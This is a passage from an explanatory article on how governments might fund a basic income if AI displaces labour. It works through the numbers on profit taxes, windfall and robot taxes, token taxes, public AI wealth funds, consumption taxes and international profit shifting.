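American GDP is about $32 trillion, so taxable profit would have to equal three quarters of GDP at the present corporate tax rate, or almost a third at a rate of 50 percent. These figures leave out the revenue the government would lose if wages collapsed. Replacing the two-thirds of federal revenue that comes from labour would take roughly another $3.6 trillion a year.

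Present profits are far smaller. The table spreads an extra tax on each of them over 340 million people.

| Yearly profit at the latest pace | Amount | Per person at 21% | Per person at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic combined | a loss | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic alone, adjusted operating profit | $10 billion | $6 | $15 |
| Nvidia, after existing taxes | $261 billion | $160 | $380 |
| All American corporate profits | about $3.7 trillion | $2,300 | $5,500 |

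*The last row applies the 11.7 percent of national income that corporations earned in late 2025 to today's economy.*

A tax that took all American corporate profit would not cover the payment, even if companies kept operating as before. The entire revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, before expenses, would give each American about $320 a year.

In practice the government also collects much less than 21 percent of corporate profits. It collected $293 billion in corporate tax in ten months, or about $350 billion a year, which is less than a tenth of profits. Some business owners pay individual income tax on their profits instead, and companies can quickly deduct much of the cost of new equipment, which lowers the effective tax rate on equipment to 6 percent. If the government also collected a tenth of the new profits, they would have to reach $50 trillion to raise $5 trillion in tax.

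Today's profits are a poor guide to what AI firms would earn in a wage collapse, because they would then be selling far more work. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, the increase in GDP would be worth about $10 trillion in an economy of today's size. If all of that increase were taxable profit and half of it went in tax, the government could barely afford the $15,000. That would require developers to keep the whole gain from AI, leaving nothing for buyers, the developers' own suppliers or workers with new skills.

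### Smaller payments

The government could lower the cost by ending other programmes. At the pace of the first ten months, Social Security costs about $1.7 trillion a year and other income support about $0.7 trillion. Using both to pay for a basic income would roughly halve the extra cost, to about $2.7 trillion, and reduce the profit needed at a 50 percent tax rate to about $5.4 trillion. But the average retiree would then lose more than a third of their benefit. Dynan and colleagues cite research finding that replacing existing benefits with a basic income would move money towards households that have no children, elderly people or disabled people.

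Paying only people who lose their jobs costs far less while there are few of them. In the scenario where capital wins, 6 percent of a labour force of 170 million is about 10 million people. Giving each of them $15,000 would cost about $150 billion a year, less than the extra revenue in the Budget Lab's rapid-growth scenario. If all 170 million lost their jobs, the payments would cost about $2.6 trillion a year, and most people would still be much poorer, since American employees now receive about $16 trillion a year in pay and benefits.

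A universal payment also costs the government less than the total it pays out if people with high incomes return the money through higher taxes. That requires some people to still have high incomes, and if wages collapsed, they would mainly be owners of capital and land.

### If prices fall

Cheaper goods would reduce the payment people need. If all prices fell by 60 percent, $6,000 would buy what $15,000 buys now, and the yearly cost of the payments would fall from about $5.1 trillion to $2 trillion. Raising $2 trillion at a tax rate of 21 percent would still require nearly $10 trillion of profit.

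AI would lower some prices more than others. It can make software, advice and eventually many goods cheaper, but it can't make more land in a city where people want to live. If a third of a $15,000 payment goes on housing, and housing prices stay the same while everything else becomes 60 percent cheaper, people would need $5,000 for housing and $4,000 for the rest to buy the same things. A $9,000 payment would cost about $3.1 trillion a year. The payment would have to be higher if rents rose because AI firms wanted the land or the power supply.

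Prices fall most when developers compete and sell AI at about its cost, which leaves little profit to tax. In the 1,000-unit example, the sole owner of the machine earned $60,000, but the price stayed near $100, so the displaced workers would still need $75,000 to live as before. Under free entry, they would need only $30,000 if everything else they bought also became 60 percent cheaper, but there would be no excess profit to fund it.

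A general fall in prices would also make existing debt harder to repay. The federal government owes about as much as the country produces in a year. If prices and dollar incomes both fell by 60 percent while output stayed the same, that debt would rise from about 100 to 250 percent of GDP without any new borrowing. RAND therefore suggests using monetary or fiscal policy to prevent a deflationary spiral. If the Federal Reserve kept average prices steady, the gain from AI would appear as higher dollar incomes, which the government could tax. The basic payment would then have to stay near $15,000.

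## Proposals to tax AI firms and what each would reach

Governments have taxed unusual profits heavily before, mostly in wartime. Britain introduced an excess profits duty at 50 percent in 1915 and raised it to 80 percent in 1917. The duty supplied about a quarter of the country's tax revenue during the First World War. In the Second World War the United States taxed excess profits at up to 95 percent, and the tax brought in more than a fifth of federal revenue in 1944 and 1945.

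Under the US excess profits tax of the Second World War, a company could measure its excess profit against its average earnings in 1936–39 or against a set return on its capital. Neither method would suit an AI developer. OpenAI has mostly made losses, so comparing its profit with earlier years would treat almost all its later profit as excess, including the return owed to investors who paid for those losses. Using a return on capital would require officials to value trained models. Very high rates also encourage waste, because at 95 percent an extra $100 of advertising costs shareholders only $5.

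Windfall taxes can also raise far less than governments expect. The American windfall profit tax of 1980 taxed the gap between each barrel of oil's selling price and a base price, rather than profits. Forecasters expected it to raise $393 billion, but largely because oil prices fell, it raised about $80 billion before Congress repealed it in 1988.

### Norway's oil

Norway taxes oil companies' profits at 78 percent, through the ordinary 22 percent company tax and a special petroleum tax. Since 2022 the special tax has been a cash-flow tax, under which a company deducts its whole investment at once and the state refunds the tax value of any loss.

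Under a 70 percent cash-flow tax, a company that spends $100 million on an oil field gets $70 million in tax relief, so it puts in $30 million of its own. If the field brings in $108 million a year later, the government takes $75.6 million and the company keeps $32.4 million. That is an 8 percent return on the company's own money, the same as without the tax. If the field brings in $200 million, the government takes $140 million and the company keeps $60 million.

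Korinek and Lockwood agree that a cash-flow tax can isolate excess profit in theory, but only if the government shares losses as fully as gains. A 70 percent tax would have required the government to pay OpenAI almost $15 billion on its 2025 operating loss.

In 2022, when gas prices soared, the Norwegian state received about 1.3 trillion kroner from petroleum, including income from fields and shares it owns. It saves the money in a fund that invests abroad. The fund was worth about $2 trillion in 2025, or more than $300,000 for each Norwegian, and the government aims to spend about 3 percent of it a year.

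Oil is easier to tax than AI because an oil field can't move. Norway's government also decides who may drill, and it can check the price and the number of barrels. An AI developer can train a model in one country, register the rights to it in another and sell access almost everywhere.

### The robot tax

In February 2017, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates suggested that a robot doing a $50,000 job should be taxed at a similar level to the worker it replaced. The European Parliament rejected a robot tax the same month.

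The standard economic advice is to tax consumption rather than the machines firms use, because taxing machines makes production less efficient. Later models produced exceptions. In *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (2022), Joao Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles concluded that a government should tax robots while workers who can no longer change occupation are still in the labour force, and stop once they retire. In *Optimal Taxation of Robots* (2023), Uwe Thuemmel found that a small tax helps a little by supporting routine workers' pay, but that the benefit becomes negligible as robots get cheaper. Korinek and Lockwood add that a robot tax can steer inventors towards machines that help workers, but not once labour has lost most of its value.

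These are arguments for protecting wages during a transition. In the earlier example, machines costing between $74,000 and $100,000 saved the firm money but left the country poorer. A 35 percent tax on machines would stop those purchases, since it would raise the price of even a $74,000 machine to about $100,000. But a $40,000 machine would cost only $54,000 with the tax, so the firm would still replace its workers.

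### The windfall clause and a tax on land

*The Windfall Clause*, a 2020 paper by Cullen O'Keefe and five coauthors, proposes a contract in which AI companies promise in advance to give away part of any enormous profit. In the paper's illustration, a company owes nothing on profit up to 0.1 percent of world output, 1 percent on profit between 0.1 and 1 percent of world output, 20 percent on profit between 1 and 10 percent, and 50 percent on anything above that. World output is roughly $120 trillion, so a company earning $260 billion a year, about Nvidia's present pace, would owe only $1.4 billion. A company earning $12 trillion would owe about $2.2 trillion.

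The clause binds only companies that sign it, and a company has the most reason to sign while it still thinks such profits are unlikely. Companies can also drop voluntary limits. OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their money, but removed the cap when it reorganized in 2025.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed an annual tax of 2.5 percent on the value of large companies and privately owned land in the essay *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021). Companies would pay in shares and landowners in cash, and a national fund would distribute both to all adults. Altman expected American companies and land to be worth about $160 trillion within ten years. Taxing that amount at 2.5 percent would provide $16,000 a year for each of 250 million adults, but he estimated the payment at $13,500 after allowing for the tax's effect on values.

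Altman probably allowed too little for the fall in land values that the tax would cause. A site that earns $5,000 a year in rent is worth $100,000 to a buyer who wants a 5 percent return. If the buyer must also pay 2.5 percent of the site's value in tax each year, the price drops to about $66,700, and the tax raises about $1,670 a year instead of the $2,500 it would raise at the original price. Whoever owns the land when the tax begins bears the whole loss. The tax doesn't reduce the amount of land, so it takes rent without reducing what the country can produce.

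A yearly levy on shares also takes part of the normal return. If a company's value grows by 8 percent a year, its existing owners would gain only about 5.3 percent, so some investments would no longer be worth making. But a company can pay the levy without cash, which suits a developer that is valuable but not yet profitable.

### Token taxes

In May 2025, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, suggested a token tax of perhaps 3 percent of AI revenue. A bill now before Congress, the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, has a similar rate. Representative Greg Casar and two colleagues introduced it on 6 August, and the House referred it to two committees (U.S. Congress, 2026). According to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026), large AI companies would owe 2 percent of the value of their tokens or 3 percent of their AI revenue, whichever is more. These rates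 would apply while unemployment is 5 percent or less and rise with unemployment above that level. The money would create jobs in construction, child care and elder care.

OpenAI and Anthropic together take in about $108 billion a year at their latest pace. Even if all of that revenue were taxable, a 3 percent tax would raise $3.2 billion, or about $10 for each American. Anthropic would owe about $2 billion, a fifth of its adjusted operating profit, and OpenAI's share would add to its losses. Linking the tax rate to unemployment would raise more money when more people need jobs, but the tax rate would also rise in an ordinary recession, and it would not reflect people who had stopped looking for work.

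A percentage tax works better than a fixed charge per token because token prices change quickly. A charge of $1 per million tokens would have added 5 percent to the price of ChatGPT-level AI in November 2022, but about 1,400 percent two years later. A fixed charge would also tax the same sentence differently across models, because they split it into different numbers of tokens.

The 1,000-unit example shows who would pay a 10 percent tax on the machine's work, and how it compares with three other taxes.

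| Tax | Anyone can buy the machine | One firm owns the machine | Machines need scarce sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of excess profit | 0 | $30,000, from the owner | 0 |
| 10% on the machine's work | $4,000, from buyers | about $9,100, from the owner | $4,000, from the landowner |
| 20% on all purchases of the product | $8,000, from buyers | $20,000, from buyers | $20,000, from buyers |
| 80% of land rent | 0 | 0 | $48,000, from the landowner |

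*Output stays at 1,000 units. Hand producers, who charge $100 before any tax on purchases, set the price in the last two columns.*

The token tax raises some revenue in every case, but competing developers pass it on to buyers. When one firm owns the machine, the price can't rise above what hand producers charge, so the owner pays the tax. Under free entry, buyers who spend their $60,000 saving on other taxed goods pay another $12,000 in consumption tax, so a general consumption tax can tax gains that buyers receive as lower prices.

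Supporters of token taxes disagree about whether businesses should pay them. In Chicago Booth Review's *How Taxing AI Could Save Jobs* (2026), the economist Raghuram Rajan recommends taxing the tokens that firms use, starting at a low rate and raising it gradually, because American employers pay social security contributions for workers but not for AI. Korinek and Lockwood would tax only consumers' use. If an insurer paid tax on the AI it used and sold its services to a factory, the tax would end up in the factory's prices too, and firms might give up useful AI to avoid it. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) also proposes exempting sales to businesses.

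The exemption protects investment, but it leaves much of what developers sell untaxed and does not stop employers from replacing staff. Rajan's version could save some jobs where AI is only slightly cheaper than a worker, but it would have little effect where AI costs a tenth as much, as with the robot tax.

Collection is also difficult when a company runs an open model on its own computers, since nobody sells it any tokens. Under the bill described in *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026), such a company would owe the tax if it used the model to reduce workforce costs, so tax officials would have to establish why it had hired fewer people. For hosted models, Irwin and colleagues want cloud providers to check the token counts that developers report, with average usage as a fallback and inspection of the model as a last resort.

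A token tax might also become less important. If income moves from software to the machines it runs on, as Growiec and colleagues expect, a tax on AI services will apply to a shrinking share of the economy.

### The layoff trap

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) argues for taxing automation because laid-off workers are also customers. In its model, a firm that replaces a worker keeps the whole saving but shares the resulting loss of sales with its competitors.

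In one of their illustrations, AI does the work of a $100 employee for $30, so the firm saves $70. Displaced workers recover 30 percent of their lost pay from new jobs or government payments, and people spend half their income on the industry's products. Each layoff then costs the industry 0.5 × 0.7 × $100, or $35, in sales. With ten equal firms, the one that automates loses only $3.50 of this. Each firm automates the fraction

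(saving − its own lost sales) ÷ k

of its tasks, where k measures how quickly further tasks get harder to automate. If k is $100, each firm automates 66.5 percent of its tasks. Firms that could make a binding agreement would count the full $35 and stop at 35 percent, which would give all of them higher profits. A tax of $31.50 per task, equal to the sales that rivals lose, would have the same effect.

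An ordinary profit tax would not change how much a firm automates, because the choice that gives the highest profit before a proportional tax also gives the highest profit after it. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say basic income fails too, since it leaves the incentive to automate unchanged. But in their equations, payments that replaced all of displaced workers' lost wages would prevent the loss of sales.

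The model is a poor guide to how much automation is best for the country. In its basic version, firms make the same quantity of goods however much they automate, so weaker spending only lowers prices. The calculation includes lost wages and profits but omits what buyers gain from lower prices. A tax that maximizes the industry's joint profit could therefore be too high for everyone else. The basic version also assumes that owners spend nothing in the industry, although Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas report that firms still automate too much when owners do spend there.

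### Taxing companies and their shareholders

Amodei's June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed funding a basic income through taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax if AI permanently reduced the demand for labour. The essay gives no rates. Anthropic published a framework of the same name with the essay, and its recommendations depend on the unemployment rate. At about 5 percent, the government would let more people hold investment accounts and let those accounts own stakes in AI companies. At 10 percent, it would expand unemployment insurance. It would introduce new taxes and public wealth funds only if unemployment reached unprecedented levels, whereas Casar's token tax would apply from the start.

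People who own no shares can also bear part of a company tax. In *Who Benefits from State Corporate Tax Cuts?* (2016), Juan Carlos Suárez Serrato and Owen Zidar estimated that when an American state cuts its company tax, firms' owners receive about 40 percent of the gain, workers 30 to 35 percent and landowners 25 to 30 percent. A lower tax attracts firms, which compete for workers and land, and a higher tax has the reverse effect. Firms can't leave a country as easily as a state, so owners probably bear more of a national tax. Owners also bear most of a tax on true excess profit, because the tax doesn't change which price and output earn the firm the most.

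A capital gains tax can raise money before a company has made much profit, because its share price already reflects the profits investors expect. An investor whose $1 billion stake had grown to $50 billion would owe about $11.7 billion at the top federal rate of 23.8 percent, but only when they sold it. Under American law, heirs who inherit shares owe no capital gains tax on any increase in value before the owner's death. Foreign investors and pension funds mostly don't pay the tax.

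Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* reports that the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy wants to tax these gains as they build up or when they pass to heirs. Elena Patel and Tracy Gordon of Brookings also prefer broad reform of capital taxation, and warn that a special tax on AI would do "far less than its supporters hope".

### Public shares in AI companies

In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Senator Bernie Sanders proposes a one-time 50 percent tax, paid in shares, to give the public half of the largest AI companies. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that the tax would apply to AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales and is unlikely to pass while Republicans control Congress. Sanders introduced the bill on 18 June, and the Senate referred it to the Finance Committee,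 according to wtfvote.us' *A bill to amend the Internal Revenue Code of 1986* (2026).

Sen. Bernie Sanders has introduced legislation to create an AI sovereign wealth fund, which his office expects to hold $7 trillion (*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). Columbia Gorge News calculates that paying out 5 percent of the fund each year would give each American about $1,045. For the fund to reach that size, the companies would have to be worth about $14 trillion in total, more than nine times Anthropic's valuation, so much of the money would probably come from large, established technology companies.

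The payout also requires $350 billion in cash every year. Half of Anthropic's adjusted operating profit is only about $5 billion a year, or $15 per American, and OpenAI makes a loss. Unless other companies in the fund paid large dividends, the government would have to sell shares to make the payments, which would reduce its share of any later profit.

Sanders's office says the companies would bear the losses if their value fell. The government would have paid nothing for its shares, but the fund and its payments would still shrink. Existing shareholders, including employees, would bear the original tax because their stakes in the company would be halved. Investors in the next AI company might demand a higher return if they expected Congress to repeat the "one-time" tax.

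A government can avoid that problem by buying shares at the market price, as Norway's fund does. That price already includes the profits investors expect, so the government earns more than a normal return only if AI companies do better than expected. Korinek and Lockwood value such a fund as insurance because it pays most in the scenarios where income from work has fallen most.

OpenAI has made a similar proposal for a "public wealth fund", and Anthropic has proposed national funds with stakes in AI, according to the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Bill Summary*. President Trump has talked about "giving back something to the public" (Fortune, 2026). Governments could also give shares directly to individuals, but Growiec and colleagues warn that ownership would become concentrated again if people could sell their shares.

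Public ownership gives the government part of the normal return as well as part of any excess profit. Like a profit tax, it raises little when competition passes the gains from automation to buyers, unless the government also owns shares in companies that supply scarce chips or power.

### From labour to consumption to capital

Korinek and Lockwood recommend moving from taxes on labour to taxes on consumption, and later to taxes on the capital of AI firms if people no longer consume most of what AI produces. In their model, the most that a labour tax can raise is

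revenue as a share of output = labour's share ÷ (1 + ε × labour's share),

where ε measures how strongly people cut their hours when tax reduces their take-home pay. If ε is 0.5, the maximum is 46 percent of output when labour's share is 60 percent, but only 4.9 percent when labour's share is 5 percent.

A consumption tax takes money from everyone who spends, including shareholders and landowners, and it doesn't penalize saving. With a 25 percent consumption tax, $100 buys $80 of goods today. If the owner saves it for a year at 8 percent, the resulting $108 buys $86.40 of goods, or 8 percent more. If investment income were taxed at 25 percent instead, the owner would have $106 after a year, a gain of 6 percent.

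Korinek and Lockwood calculate that a consumption tax replacing all other US taxes would need a rate of about 37.5 percent. A basic income of $15,000 would then buy about as much as $10,900 would without the tax, so the government would have to raise the payment. Retired people who had already paid income tax on their savings would also pay tax again when they spent them. Even so, a consumption tax that funds equal payments to everyone helps poorer people overall, because the rich pay more tax and receive the same amount back.

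Very high consumption taxes encourage evasion and lead people to do more for themselves at home, and free AI services have no price to tax. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, find that if these problems keep the rate down, some tax on the normal return becomes worthwhile, even though it discourages investment. They also favour taxing land and monopoly profits throughout. They disclose that Korinek holds an unpaid position on the Economic Advisory Council of Anthropic, which has an interest in which taxes governments choose. Anthropic had no say in the analysis.

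Consumption taxes would fail if AI companies reinvested nearly everything they earned. In a model of this case, an AI system owns all the capital and people live on the tax it pays. The best yearly tax on the capital and what it has produced is about 4 percent, the rate at which people are assumed to discount consumption a year later. If capital of 100 grows to 120 in a year, the government takes 4.8 and the remaining 115.2 keeps growing.

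If people care more about spreading consumption evenly over time, the best tax in Korinek and Lockwood's example is about 11 percent. People would receive 12.7 in the first year, compared with 4.8 under the lower tax, but after about 14 years the lower tax would bring in more each year because it leaves more capital to grow. Korinek and Lockwood assume that the AI system obeys the tax law and cannot move its capital where it can't be taxed.

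### When the profits are in another country

Multinational companies often shift profits by registering valuable rights in a low-tax country and charging their other branches to use them. Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* estimates that this costs governments $100 billion to $240 billion a year. Even without tax havens, most of a multinational's corporate tax goes to its home country. Google pays more than 80 percent of its corporate tax in the United States but earns less than half its revenue there.

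More than 140 countries agreed to a plan to share these taxes more widely. Its first part, Pillar One, would let countries tax some of the largest companies' profit according to where their customers are. Suppose an AI company has $100 billion of revenue and $30 billion of profit, and a tenth of its sales are in Brazil. Profit above 10 percent of revenue is $20 billion, and countries could share out a quarter of it, or $5 billion. Brazil could tax $500 million of that, raising $125 million at a rate of 25 percent. A 3 percent token tax on the $10 billion of Brazilian sales would raise $300 million, even if the company made a loss.

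That is why Irwin and colleagues think token taxes would help countries without AI firms. But if developers compete, Brazilian customers would pay most of the $300 million through higher prices. The tax would fall on the foreign seller mainly if it already charged as much as customers were willing to pay.

Pillar One has stalled, mainly because of American objections. Pillar Two, a minimum tax of 15 percent on large multinationals, is going ahead without American companies, so it would not apply to OpenAI or Anthropic. Windfall Trust proposes raising the minimum for the most profitable companies, but accepts that political conditions would have to change first. Countries that act alone risk retaliation. Canada cancelled a 3 percent tax on large digital companies in June 2025 after Trump broke off trade talks over it.

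### Data centres and investment

Some American proposals would tax the data centres that run AI. Leddy reports that Senator Ron Wyden wants to stop data centres from immediately deducting the full cost of equipment and to tax their operators' receipts. Representative Andrea Salinas has introduced a bill to tax large data centres' electricity at 1 cent per kilowatt-hour, which she expects to raise $1.76 billion a year, or about $5 for each American.

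The Tax Foundation objects that limiting deductions for American data centres could send investment abroad, and prefers to tax the profits from that investment. The objection is strong against taxes on buildings and equipment, because a company can serve many American customers from another country. It is weaker against a tax on American customers' use of AI, which a company would owe wherever its computers were. A use tax can still discourage investment if it reduces sales.

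Korinek and Lockwood oppose early taxes on computing equipment for the same reason they oppose robot taxes, but they treat the companies that make the equipment differently. A tax on every AI chip would make computing more expensive and slow the construction of data centres, while a tax on a chipmaker's monopoly profit would avoid both effects if officials could separate that profit from the return on earlier research. Nvidia currently earns more monopoly profit than any AI developer.
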